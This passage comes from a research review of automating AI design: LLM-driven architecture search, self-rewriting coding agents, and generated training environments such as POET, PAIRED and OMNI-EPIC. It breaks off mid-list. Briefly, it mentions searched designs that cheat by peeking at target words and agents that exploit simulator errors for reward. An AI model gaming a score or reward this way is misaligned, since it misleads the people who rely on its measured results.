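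The form of the rule is a serious obstacle to using it with LLMs. For every possible action, a Disco103 agent has to output 600 numbers (*z*) and a prediction of the next policy after that action (*p*). An Atari game has at most 18 actions, but an LLM chooses each piece of a word from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000, so at every position in the text *z* would contain 90 million numbers and *p* would contain 22.5 billion. Researchers would have to redesign these outputs, for example by applying them to a few likely words at a time, and then probably repeat the search.

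So far they have learned much smaller parts of the rule. *AMFT* (2025) uses a meta-gradient to set one number, the balance between imitating worked solutions and learning from reward. It estimates, one step ahead, which kind of training would do more to improve results on separate test problems, and gives that kind more weight. This is almost the same calculation as in the worked example, and it adds little computation because ordinary training already provides most of the gradients.

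In *Beyond KL Divergence*, Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026) replaced the usual KL divergence penalty, which stops an LLM from moving too far from its original behaviour during RL, with a function computed by a small network. They used an evolutionary method to improve that network over 180 training runs. An LLM with 1.7 billion weights trained with the evolved network solved only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points more Python programming problems than one trained with the network's random starting weights. Its results varied less from run to run and its answers were 15% shorter, but Yuan and colleagues concluded that random weights were good enough for most purposes. On school mathematics problems, a simple penalty they designed by hand raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%.

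## Language models as the searchers

Conventional architecture search and DiscoRL can each find only designs that fit a form people specified in advance. Researchers have tried to get around this limit by having an LLM write every candidate as a program. The search can then reach any design that a program can express, whether it is an architecture, an update rule or the code of an AI agent.

### How the search changes

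The details vary between systems, but the basic loop is the same:

1. The LLM reads its instructions, the code of one or more earlier candidates, and a record of past attempts and their scores.
2. It writes a new version of the code, usually with a reason why the change should help.
3. Another program runs the code and computes a score. For an architecture, this means training a network.
4. The system adds the code, the score and often a written analysis to the record, and the LLM tries again.

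If a_k is the k-th candidate and S_k its score, the next candidate is a random draw

$$a_{k+1} \sim q\big(\,\cdot \mid \text{instructions},\ a_1, S_1, \dots, a_k, S_k\big),$$

where q stands for the probabilities that the LLM gives to different programs. Regularised evolution also changes its candidates at random, but it knows nothing about which changes tend to work. An LLM favours changes that resemble the code and research papers it learned from. This saves a lot of computation, because most random programs are useless, as So and colleagues found in the search that produced Primer. The drawback is that a design unlike anything in the literature is very unlikely to come up, even though the space contains it. The LLM's weights usually stay fixed during the search, so whatever it learns from failed experiments it learns in context.

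The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025. People give it a starting program, mark the parts it may change and write the scoring function. Two Gemini models then propose changes, a fast one to generate many ideas and a stronger one to improve their quality. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method known since 1969 needs 49. It also improved the rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications on Google's chips. The new rule made these multiplications 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. DeepMind developed the rule on half of the matrix sizes its users needed and tested it on the other half, and the gain carried over.

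### ASI-ARCH

Correctness and running time are easy to measure exactly, but the quality of an architecture is harder to measure because a small network trained briefly is only a rough guide to a large one. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried the loop on this problem with a system called ASI-ARCH, which searched for better forms of linear attention. Linear attention designs keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each word with all the earlier ones. The search started from DeltaNet, a human design.

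One LLM agent proposes an architecture and writes the code, another trains the network and fixes bugs, and a third analyses the result. The system also has a library of about 150 entries drawn from roughly 100 papers on linear attention. After each experiment it looks up the three entries most relevant to the design's weaknesses. A candidate's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\,\sigma(\Delta_{loss}) + \sigma(\Delta_{benchmark}) + \text{judge}\,\big],$$

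where the Δ terms are improvements over DeltaNet in prediction error and test results, σ keeps either from dominating, and the last term is an LLM's grade for qualities such as novelty and elegance. ASI-ARCH discards any candidate whose training error is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, since it has probably found a way to look ahead at the words it should be predicting.

The search ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights, and 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million weights and kept 105 that they considered better than the state of the art. Finally, they trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The table shows how many percentage points each gained over DeltaNet. Mamba2 is a leading human design.

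| Architecture | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
| HierGateNet | +0.83 | +0.66 | +0.75 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.68 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| PathGateFusionNet | +0.86 | −0.11 | +0.44 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | +0.19 | +0.07 |

The best design gained almost three times as much as Mamba2, but one of the five finalists did worse than Mamba2. The gains were also smaller on the new tests. Mamba2 shows a similar drop even though it did not come from the search, so the reason may be that the new tests separate the models less well, rather than that the search fitted its designs to the first eight tests.

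Differences of under a point are hard to interpret. Gated DeltaNet, which its human designers published as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet here, mostly because of a single test. Nearly a third of the winning design's advantage also comes from one test.

The new architectures also need more computing resources, which is a drawback in a family of designs whose main purpose is efficiency. All five finalists trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet might have closed some of the performance gap if it had trained for as long as the finalists did.

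There is better evidence that the ideas behind the designs are useful. ASI-ARCH summarised the features its 105 best architectures shared, mostly ways of routing information along several paths, and applied them to three other human designs with 340 million weights. The selected variants scored 2.05 points higher than GLA, 0.35 higher than Mamba2 and 0.14 higher than HGRN2. GLA resembles DeltaNet most closely, and the other two had less room for improvement.

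### AgentNAS and the division of labour

ASI-ARCH uses LLMs both to invent architectures and to search among them. AgentNAS, by Jeong and colleagues, gives part of the search to an evolutionary algorithm. An LLM first proposes complete architectures with their training recipes, and the system tests up to 160 of them. The LLM then divides the best one into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, which allows up to about 10^18 combinations. Regularised evolution searches these combinations, testing up to 160 of them.

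AgentNAS beat every published baseline on 11 of 17 tasks, including networks that experts had designed for the task. Most of these results come from single runs. The team repeated six tasks ten times, with these percentage errors:

| Task | Best earlier method | AgentNAS, single run | LLM alone, ten-run mean | LLM then evolution, ten-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images on a sphere | 48.23 | 38.71 | 47.42 | 45.21 |
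| Tiled photographs | 7.72 | 8.48 | 10.34 | 9.09 |
| Chess outcomes | 31.17 | 31.39 | 36.59 | 34.59 |
| Hand gestures | 6.37 | 8.04 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| Fluid flow | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Language identification | 2.08 | 0.49 | 1.64 | 2.10 |

The averages are worse than the single runs on all six tasks, and in language identification the complete system no longer leads. The count of 11 wins is therefore probably a little too high. Adding evolution made a statistically significant improvement on the first three tasks but not on the others.

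LLM proposals improved quickly and then levelled off. Jeong and colleagues compared runs that continued with the LLM against runs that switched to evolution, with the same total budget. Switching gave better results for several combinations of task and model. An LLM tends to propose each architecture from scratch, while evolution recombines parts of existing ones.

The LLM's most useful output may have been the search space. On the tiled photographs, random search reached an error of 11.28% after 160 tests in the LLM's space, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 tests in a general space designed by people. Earlier experiments had found that the space matters more than the search method, and here an LLM designed the space. Weaker LLMs sometimes failed at this step, although they could propose good starting architectures.

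Recalling published solutions can explain only part of the LLM's success. For seven of the tasks, Jeong and colleagues withheld what the data represented, and the LLM worked it out only for chess. AgentNAS still averaged 13.06% error on those seven tasks, compared with 15.04% for the best of six conventional methods on each task. These are all small problems, however, and every network had to fit on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory.

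### Agents that edit training code

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reduced the loop to three files in *autoresearch* (2026). The first contains the data and the scoring method, which stay fixed. The second contains a small language model and its training code, which an LLM agent may edit freely. A person writes the third, a page of instructions. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, and the agent keeps a change only if the model's predictions improve. The agent can run about 100 experiments overnight.

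Karpathy had an agent work on a 12-layer model for two days. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, and these also improved a 24-layer model. The agent found, for example, that the attention layers were missing a scaling factor (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026). The benchmark for the larger model is how long eight H100 chips take to train a model better than GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. The agent's changes cut this time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Earlier that year, Karpathy's own changes had cut it from 3.04 to 2.76 hours in one week, according to the leaderboard on Mintlify.

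Critics called this ordinary tuning. Karpathy disagreed in the online discussion of hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026). He pointed to a second round, which had cut the time to 1.65 hours partly through new architecture code, including an extra skip connection. But he had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model quickly. The agent chose, adapted and tested those ideas, and some worked. Another commenter later argued that a standard statistical method would have found most of the agent's changes much faster, but did not test this.

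The LLM in *autoresearch* does not change as it gains experience. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) proposes training it with RL, using the improvement in the small model as the reward. The paper reports that the small model's error after one night was 2.681 bits per byte, compared with 2.734 when the LLM did not have this training and 2.847 with the starting code. It does not report testing whether the changes helped a larger model.

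The paper's problems make these figures weak evidence. It compares a trained version of Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o without that training, so the better result could come from the choice of LLM. Anthropic has not published the weights of Claude Sonnet 4, and the paper does not explain how the team could have modified them. The abstract mentions about 300 overnight experiments, but the results table lists 101. One of the paper's reward formulas has the wrong sign and would penalise improvement. Training the searcher is still a reasonable idea, and it would make the loop a form of meta-learning in the full sense.

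### A ten-week run

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed a single agent for ten weeks and about 100 experiments. The agent's task was to improve an image network with an unusual kind of attention, which relates the network's channels to one another instead of parts of the image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this kind of attention so that the agent could not simply copy a standard design.

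Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, but about 80% of the gain came from the agent's first successful idea, which was to add a feed-forward layer to each attention block. Transformers have had such layers since 2017, so the agent was mostly repairing a weak starting point. On ImageNet, a much harder test, 18 further ideas raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%, and the improved network had 20% more weights.

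Some lessons from the small networks did not hold for larger ones. Blending pairs of training images hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10 but helped on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. The agent kept its old settings until the researchers told it to retune them. Karpathy's changes still worked when the number of layers was doubled, so such reversals do not always happen, but every search that tests ideas on small models risks them.

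The agent also got stuck. It kept a change only if accuracy improved immediately, which ruled out any idea that needed two or three steps to work. After one long run of failures, it wrote in its log that it should try a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another small variation. Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of this on the keep-or-discard rule, which they had written. They suggest setting aside part of the budget for bold ideas and letting the agent return to abandoned designs.

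### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine already does the second of these. It tests each rewrite of its own code, where Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine demanded a proof, and it works in four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of programming agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. An LLM reads records of the parent's work on test problems and suggests an improvement.
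3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

The first agent could only run commands and edit files. After 80 rounds, the best one solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software, compared with 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. These changes also helped when the team switched to a different underlying LLM. A version without the archive did much worse, and so did one in which the original agent made all the changes.

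Testing can measure how good an agent is now, but not how good its descendants will be. The original Gödel machine's proofs accounted for descendants because they covered all later rewrites. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber's group published in October 2025, estimates an agent's potential from test results, favouring agents whose descendants have solved the largest share of their tasks. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants solve only 30%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants 55%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to build on A, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would build on B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent was developed with the small model GPT-5 mini. When run on GPT-5, it matched the best human-built agents on a related set of tasks.

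In *Hyperagents*, agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. Some added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance without being asked to. But all three systems leave the LLM frozen, so the model limits how much they can improve.

### LLMs compared with other ways of finding RL algorithms

Most of these studies do not compare their search method with a very different kind, but Goldie and colleagues did so for RL in 2025. They tried to improve several parts of an RL algorithm, including the optimiser and the function that discourages large changes to the policy. In one approach, they represented the part as a neural network and trained it, mostly by evolution. In another, they had an LLM, OpenAI's o3-mini, propose formulas in code. They also tried distillation, training a second network or fitting a short formula to imitate a learned network.

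The LLM needed to test only tens of algorithms, whereas a search over random formulas may need tens of thousands. For the function that limits policy changes, the LLM's proposals did worst on the training environments and best on new ones. They stayed close to the LLM's starting point, PPO, a widely used human-designed algorithm that works reasonably well almost everywhere. The evolved network fitted its training environments better than the LLM's proposals did.

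The LLM failed badly at designing one optimiser with about 20 inputs, such as how long training had gone on and how many neurons had stopped responding. It could not combine these inputs into a working formula, and many of its programs crashed. When it started from Adam, a standard optimiser, its best proposal beat the evolved network on new environments, but that proposal was nearly identical to Adam and benefited from a learning rate tuned separately for each environment. The team could not use the LLM for LPG, the learned rule from 2020, because no known formula offered a suitable starting point.

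Goldie and colleagues recommend LLMs when a good algorithm already exists and the inputs are easy to understand, and evolved networks when there are many inputs. Fitting a short formula to a learned network rarely helped. Training a second network of the same size to imitate it sometimes improved results on new environments and needed no further experience. LLMs have improved a great deal since o3-mini, so their difficulty with many inputs may not last.

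*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* tests whether a newer LLM can find algorithms that differ from the familiar ones. The experiment barred the LLM from using standard mechanisms, such as value functions learned from later predictions. GPT-5.2 rewrote complete update rules over ten generations, and each candidate rule trained agents five times in each of five environments. Claude 4.5 Opus did the same in separate runs but produced much weaker rules.

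The two best rules both learn a model of the environment and plan a few steps ahead with it. In the five environments that the search had not used, the better rule scored 248 at making a simulated swimmer move, compared with 95 for PPO. But it scored only 1,604 at making a two-legged robot walk, compared with 3,163 for PPO and 4,595 for SAC, another human-designed algorithm. It tied with them at balancing a pole, and its results on the other two tasks were close to theirs. These scores come from the peak of each training run, and the agents often got worse afterwards.

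Adding one of the forbidden mechanisms to this rule lowered its best scores, so the rule was not just a poor substitute for a standard algorithm. The team still describes both rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms. Planning with a learned model, which the LLM used when other mechanisms were forbidden, is an old human idea.

### Have LLMs fulfilled the plan to automate design?

Supporters argue that LLMs go beyond earlier automated search. Xu and colleagues describe ASI-ARCH as a shift from automated optimisation to "automated innovation", and the paper's original title called it an "AlphaGo moment" for architecture discovery. Karpathy stresses that an LLM learns from one experiment to the next and can make any change to the code. LLMs do now perform tasks that earlier searches left to people, such as designing the search space. AlphaEvolve has also begun to improve its own development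 by slightly speeding up the training of the models it runs on.

The sceptical reading is that the plan worked only after people had built the searcher by hand and written the papers it learned from, whereas Clune had hoped that a search could start from much simpler ingredients. An analysis of ASI-ARCH's designs, itself done by an LLM, shows where the ideas came from:

| Origin of design ideas | All 1,773 designs | Best 105 |
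|---|---|---|
| Human literature | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original to the LLM | 10.1% | 6.6% |

Original ideas were rare, and even rarer among the best designs. Safdar and Saadeldin similarly compare their agent to a "well-read research assistant". But human researchers also take most of their ideas from earlier papers, and ASI-ARCH's instructions to the LLM included three library entries each time. The middle row is more encouraging for supporters, because ideas from the system's own experiments were more common among the successful designs. In a later test, GPT-5.5 rather than people compiled the library, and the search did about as well over its first 120 results. That removed one human task, although people still wrote the papers in the library.

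The sceptical reading is right about the past, since no search has produced broad ability from simple ingredients. Future progress depends on whether LLMs can keep finding good designs once they have used up the ideas in the literature. ASI-ARCH was still finding them at a steady rate when it stopped, but proposals levelled off in AgentNAS and progress nearly ceased in the ten-week run. ASI-ARCH's main search used o3 and GPT-4.1, and newer models, which have since proved famous conjectures in mathematics, may be more inventive. One test would be to train a capable LLM only on text from before 2017 and see whether it could discover the transformer.

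## Where the training tasks come from

Reinforcement learning, meta-learning and architecture search can only select for what their training tasks reward. A narrow set of tasks tends to produce a narrow result, whether the search is for an architecture, an agent that adapts in memory or an update rule such as DiscoRL's. Training a general learner therefore requires a very broad range of tasks, and people made most of the tasks that exist now.

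Making training tasks by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. To train it in simulation, somebody has to describe how the objects may lie, including the rare arrangements that cause trouble. The tasks also have to suit what the agent can already do, which changes as it learns. Several research groups have therefore tried using algorithms to invent the tasks while the agents learn.

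### POET's obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, applied this idea to a simulated two-legged walker. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It passes a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained agent, then repeats four steps:

1. It copies courses whose agents already score at least 200, and changes the copies at random, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps.
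2. It tries the parent course's agent on each copy and keeps the copy only if the score is between 50 and 300. The most unusual copies get priority, and when the population is full the oldest courses drop out.
3. It trains each agent on its own course, by testing 512 random variations of the agent's weights and moving the weights towards the better ones.
4. From time to time it tries every agent on every other course. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, it takes over.

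Suppose an agent scores 250 on its own course and 120 on a copy with wider gaps. POET keeps the copy because the agent can make some progress there but still has something to learn. It would reject a copy on which the agent scored −80 or 310.

The fourth step was essential. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET moved a copy to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling but eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this agent back to the flat course, where its upright walk scored 349. The crouching agent scored only 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched off all transfers, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses. These had gaps at least twice as wide as in a standard hard version of the task, as well as higher stumps and much rougher ground.

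Training directly on POET's courses failed. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The agents learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop. They would usually have lost 100 points by trying to cross, so training through small changes to their behaviour did not lead them to try.

The researchers also compared POET with a simple curriculum that started on flat ground and made the obstacles gradually harder until they matched the target course. Agents trained this way often succeeded on the easiest class of targets but fell well short on the two harder ones. A fixed rule generated the curriculum, so the experiment does not show that POET would beat a skilled human teacher. The comparison also favoured POET because all the targets were courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET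 cannot guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance. They gave the curriculum as much training as POET had spent on the target's line of ancestors, but did not count POET's training on other courses at the same time.

POET could only produce two-dimensional obstacle courses, however long it ran. Five kinds of setting, each with a maximum value, described every course, and the walker's body and the form of the reward never changed.

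### Choosing tasks by regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points are specific to one game. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, judges difficulty by comparing two agents instead. A designer network builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time. The learner and a rival agent both attempt the maze, and the designer's reward is the learner's regret,

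$$\text{regret}(E) = U_E(\text{rival}) - U_E(\text{learner}),$$

where U_E is an agent's discounted return in maze E. The rival earns the same reward as the designer, so it tries to do well wherever the learner does badly. Three cases show why this is useful. The last column gives the reward for a designer that simply tries to make the learner fail, a common alternative.

| Maze | Rival's return | Learner's return | Regret | Reward for making the learner fail |
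|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 |
| Instructive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.2 |

PAIRED's designer gets the highest reward for an instructive maze, whereas the alternative designer gets it for an impossible one. In the experiments, designers of the alternative kind did put the goal out of reach.

Rewarding regret also pushes the designer towards the easiest maze that the learner cannot yet solve. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rival earns about 0.82 for reaching the goal at step 20 and about 0.37 at step 100. If the learner fails in both mazes, the shorter one gives the designer more reward. Once the learner masters short mazes, the designer has to build longer ones, so the mazes get harder without anyone specifying the sequence in advance.

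Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained by a designer that was itself trained to make them fail, and none for agents trained on random mazes. In another, called Maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups never did. PAIRED's designer had learned to build long corridors, which random placement almost never produces. PAIRED's agents still failed most of the time, and the test mazes had the same rules and kinds of object as the training mazes.

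The method's weak point is that it measures regret against a rival agent, whereas true regret compares the learner with the best possible agent, which nobody has. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, its measured regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze. The team proved that the learner's worst-case regret is as small as possible if training reaches an equilibrium, but training several agents against one another does not always reach one.

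### Language models that write environments

POET and PAIRED can only adjust the settings of a world that people have already programmed. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had LLMs write the program. Clune was one of the senior authors, and the aim was to get closer to his "Darwin Complete" generator. Their system works as follows:

1. An LLM reads descriptions of several similar tasks from an archive, including some that the agents failed, and proposes a new one that should be both learnable and interesting.
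2. An LLM writes the environment in Python, including the physics of the scene, the reward and the condition for ending an episode. If the code does not run, the LLM sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. An LLM compares the result with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting.
4. An RL algorithm trains an agent on the task, starting from an agent that has mastered a similar one.
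5. A separate piece of LLM-written code checks whether the agent succeeded. If it did not, the LLM may revise the environment, and the task eventually enters the archive as a success or a failure.

In one run, a simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. After the robot failed to push a box on a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later tasks with platforms. Agents learned 16 tasks in this run and failed 6, and the system rejected one as uninteresting.

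Those totals depend on the success checker, whose verdicts matched those of human judges only 72.7% of the time. At that rate, human judges would disagree with about 6 of the 22 verdicts. The system also trained a separate agent for each task, and Faldor and colleagues offer no evidence that any one agent could do several tasks.

Python can express any environment that a computer can simulate, but the team restricted the LLM to one physics simulator and, in the main experiments, one robot with six possible actions. As in architecture search, an LLM is also unlikely to propose anything far from its training data.

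### Worlds without a program

A world model such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, does away with the program altogether. Edwardsson (2026), in *WorldTUI*, describes the idea: where a game engine would calculate the scene, a network predicts the next frame from what the user does. If x_t is the picture at moment t and u_t the action, the next picture is a random draw

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x_1, u_1, \dots, x_t, u_t).$$

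An agent could practise in such a world as it would in a game, without anybody writing rules for gravity or doors.

Edwardsson built a miniature version that imitates a computer terminal. The network has 360 million weights and learned from recorded sessions with real programs. It can create files, run a text editor and usually recall what the user wrote a few commands earlier, although no file system exists behind the screen. But a mistyped command can reveal that the terminal is an imitation. A learned world is convincing in situations that resemble its training data but may be wrong in others, and a learning agent will try many things that the recordings do not contain.

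Researchers have begun to use agents to find those errors. In *Exploration Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, Savov (2025) rewarded an agent for reaching situations where a Genie-type model was uncertain what would come next. Training the model on the resulting data made its pictures more accurate and more responsive to the controls. Odyssey's *Introducing PROWL* describes a similar system, tested in Minecraft, that saves the model's failures and concentrates on the ones not yet fixed. World Labs released a newer world model in September 2026 and says in *Atlas* (2026) that it can turn video of real places into simulations for robots.

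A learned world does not supply a task, so a person or another program still has to set a goal and decide whether the agent has reached it. OMNI-EPIC's checker could read the exact position of every object from the simulator, but a world that consists only of images has no record of those positions. Faldor and colleagues tried models that judge success from images and found them too inaccurate to use.

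### Practice software for LLM agents

By 2026, several developers were generating environments to train LLMs to operate computers. Real websites and office systems are poorly suited to training because they require logins and an agent's mistakes may be hard to undo. The developers therefore have LLMs build imitations, which the developers can reset at will.

Vineet, Abdali and colleagues argue in *Echoverse* that such environments are now easy to produce in bulk, and that the difficulty now lies in what each one contains. An imitation shop, for example, is of little use if its buttons do nothing. Their system turns written specifications into working applications, targets the interactions that an agent gets wrong, and updates the applications as the agent improves. According to Microsoft's *Echoverse* blog post, the strictest test of a new task is whether an agent can complete it through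 the application's real interface. This test removes impossible tasks, as regret does in PAIRED.

Other projects guard against tasks that are too easy. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) treats task creation as a game between two agents, one of which writes the tasks. The collection is meant to become more varied and difficult over time. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) trains agents to make discoveries by experiment. It includes a level only after showing that strategies without deductive reasoning rarely succeed on it. Otherwise an agent could earn the reward by guessing, and training would reinforce the guesses.

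These systems follow POET's principle that a task should be possible but not yet easy. The LLM adds a much wider range of tasks, drawn from its training text about how people work.

### Do agents improve on tasks nobody generated?

PAIRED's results on human-designed mazes are direct evidence that training on generated tasks can prepare agents for tasks designed by people. The results of AdA and GREMLIN on human-designed tasks also suggest this. But the gains were limited, and PAIRED and AdA tested their agents only in the simulated worlds where the agents had trained.

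The effect of generated environments on LLM agents is difficult to isolate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3, but its training tasks are secret, so its success cannot establish how much generated environments help. A convincing experiment would train one copy of a model on generated environments and another on human-made ones, using the same amount of computation, then test both on real work that neither set of environments had imitated.

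In November 2026, a result from the company Induction Labs seemed to come close to this. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reported that a model trained on experience it had discovered for itself beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark kept out of its training. The method reportedly reached up to five times as many different states. The company does not appear to have published a paper or data, so the result remains unconfirmed. Even if confirmed, it would not show a model inventing new environments, because the model explored an existing terminal. The model was also a world model of a terminal, so the benchmark may measure how well it predicts a terminal's responses rather than how well it uses one to do a job.

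### Can anyone measure what is interesting?

Critics can object that all these generators lack a sound measure of a worthwhile task. Regret and similar formulas identify tasks from which an agent can learn something, but countless learnable tasks are not worth learning, such as Faldor and colleagues' example of kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. A formula for novelty has the opposite problem, because random noise is always new. Faldor and colleagues report that earlier attempts to optimise such formulas produced pathological results.

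OMNI-EPIC uses an LLM to judge which tasks are interesting, since the LLM has absorbed human ideas of what is interesting from a great deal of text. Without these judgements, the system produced a significantly narrower range of tasks. Its agents also learned fewer tasks that counted as new and interesting, but this result is partly circular because an LLM decided which tasks were interesting enough to count.

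A better reply is to judge a measure by what agents can do afterwards. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 formulas for what is worth exploring. Each agent explored without task reward and built a world model from what it saw. The team tested how well that model supported specific tasks. Curiosity, which rewards an agent for finding things it cannot yet predict well, was the best general approach. In simulated bodies, several formulas did as well as training on the task itself. In the survival game Craftax, the best formula reached only 51% of the performance of task training, and many formulas based on variety or control were no better than exploring at random.

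The best formula also changed with the environment and with how the agent represented what it saw. So a generator does not need a perfect definition of "interesting", but people may need to test its measure again in each new setting. They still have to use their judgement to choose the tests, but writing a few hundred good test tasks is easier than writing millions of training tasks.

### Will skills from invented worlds work in ours?

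Sutton's objection that generated worlds are tiny compared with the real one applies to all these systems. Learned worlds may also contain errors that look realistic. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" even for video models that produce beautiful but physically impossible flames. Such errors are a bigger problem in RL, because an agent will exploit any error that brings reward. If a cup in the simulation never slips, nothing in training teaches a robot to grip it firmly.

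Supporters reply that training in the real world is often impractical. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that the main obstacle for agents is now the time and resources that interaction takes, since a robot moves in real time, training a model can take days and checking a scientific result can take months. An imperfect simulation could still help if its errors were small enough. Import AI (2025) describes encouraging evidence from Ctrl-World, a learned simulator for robots. The simulator ranked robot control programs in much the same order as real trials did, and extra training on data it generated raised the robots' success rates.

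How well this reply works depends on the kind of task. An imitation web application is software, just like a real one, so a skill learned there will probably carry over. A robot simulator is further from reality, but engineers can check it against recordings and real trials. The objection is hardest to answer for tasks that involve people over long periods, such as teaching a class or running a company. A generator can invent customers and pupils, but their reactions come from a model's predictions of how people behave, and it could take months of real work to discover where those predictions are wrong.

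## What the three methods add together and what they cost

Clune argued that architecture search, learned update rules and generated tasks need one another. Nobody appears to have published a large system that searches for an architecture and an update rule together across many RL tasks, let alone one that also invents the tasks. In 2008 Andrea Soltoggio and colleagues came close with very small networks, evolving their wiring together with the rules for changing their connections so that a simulated agent could keep track of a moving reward in a maze. Work on modern networks has mostly combined two of the three parts at a time.

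### Systems that combine the parts

*Learning to reinforcement learn for Neural Architecture Search* (Gomez Robles and Vanschoren, 2019) uses all three methods, but only to design image classifiers. An RL agent builds a network one layer at a time, and its reward is the network's accuracy after a short training run. Like RL², the agent remembers its earlier actions and rewards. It was trained on three datasets (handwritten characters, flowers and textures) and then, with its weights fixed, designed networks for aircraft and birds. After longer training, the best of these networks identified 50% of the aircraft and 24% of the birds, compared with 31% and 7% for a shortened version of VGG19, a well-known human design. But the agent's designs did not improve during the test, and it chose much the same mixture of layers for both datasets, apparently because it had learned one good kind of design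 and reused it.

Elsken, Staffler and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning of Neural Architectures for Few-Shot Learning*, merged meta-learning with DARTS in a system called MetaNAS. A meta-learner can treat the architecture scores in DARTS like weights and learn good starting values for both. For each task T, the inner loop takes a few steps from the shared weights θ_0 and scores a_0 to the task's own values, θ_T and a_T. The outer loop then moves the shared values towards the results:

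$$\theta_0 \leftarrow \theta_0 + \beta \sum_T (\theta_T - \theta_0), \qquad a_0 \leftarrow a_0 + \beta_a \sum_T (a_T - a_0),$$

where β and β_a are learning rates. A single run of meta-training therefore produces both the weights and the architecture. An earlier system, AutoMeta, repeated the meta-training for every architecture it considered, which took about 100 GPU-days. MetaNAS took about a week on one GPU. When it had to tell five new kinds of object apart after seeing one photograph of each, it was right 54.9% of the time, compared with 50.5% for AutoMeta's network and 48.2% for a hand-made one. On handwritten characters AutoMeta's network was slightly better.

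Miao, Song and colleagues (2021) searched for the architecture of an RL agent in *Differentiable Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RL-DARTS, puts the DARTS mixture of operations inside the agent's image-processing network. On some ProcGen games, the resulting networks scored up to 2.5 times as much as a strong hand-designed network. With the PPO algorithm, though, the averages over all 16 games were almost identical, at 0.709 and 0.708.

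Franke, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evolved agents while they were learning. Their system, SEARL, repeats four steps with a population of 20:

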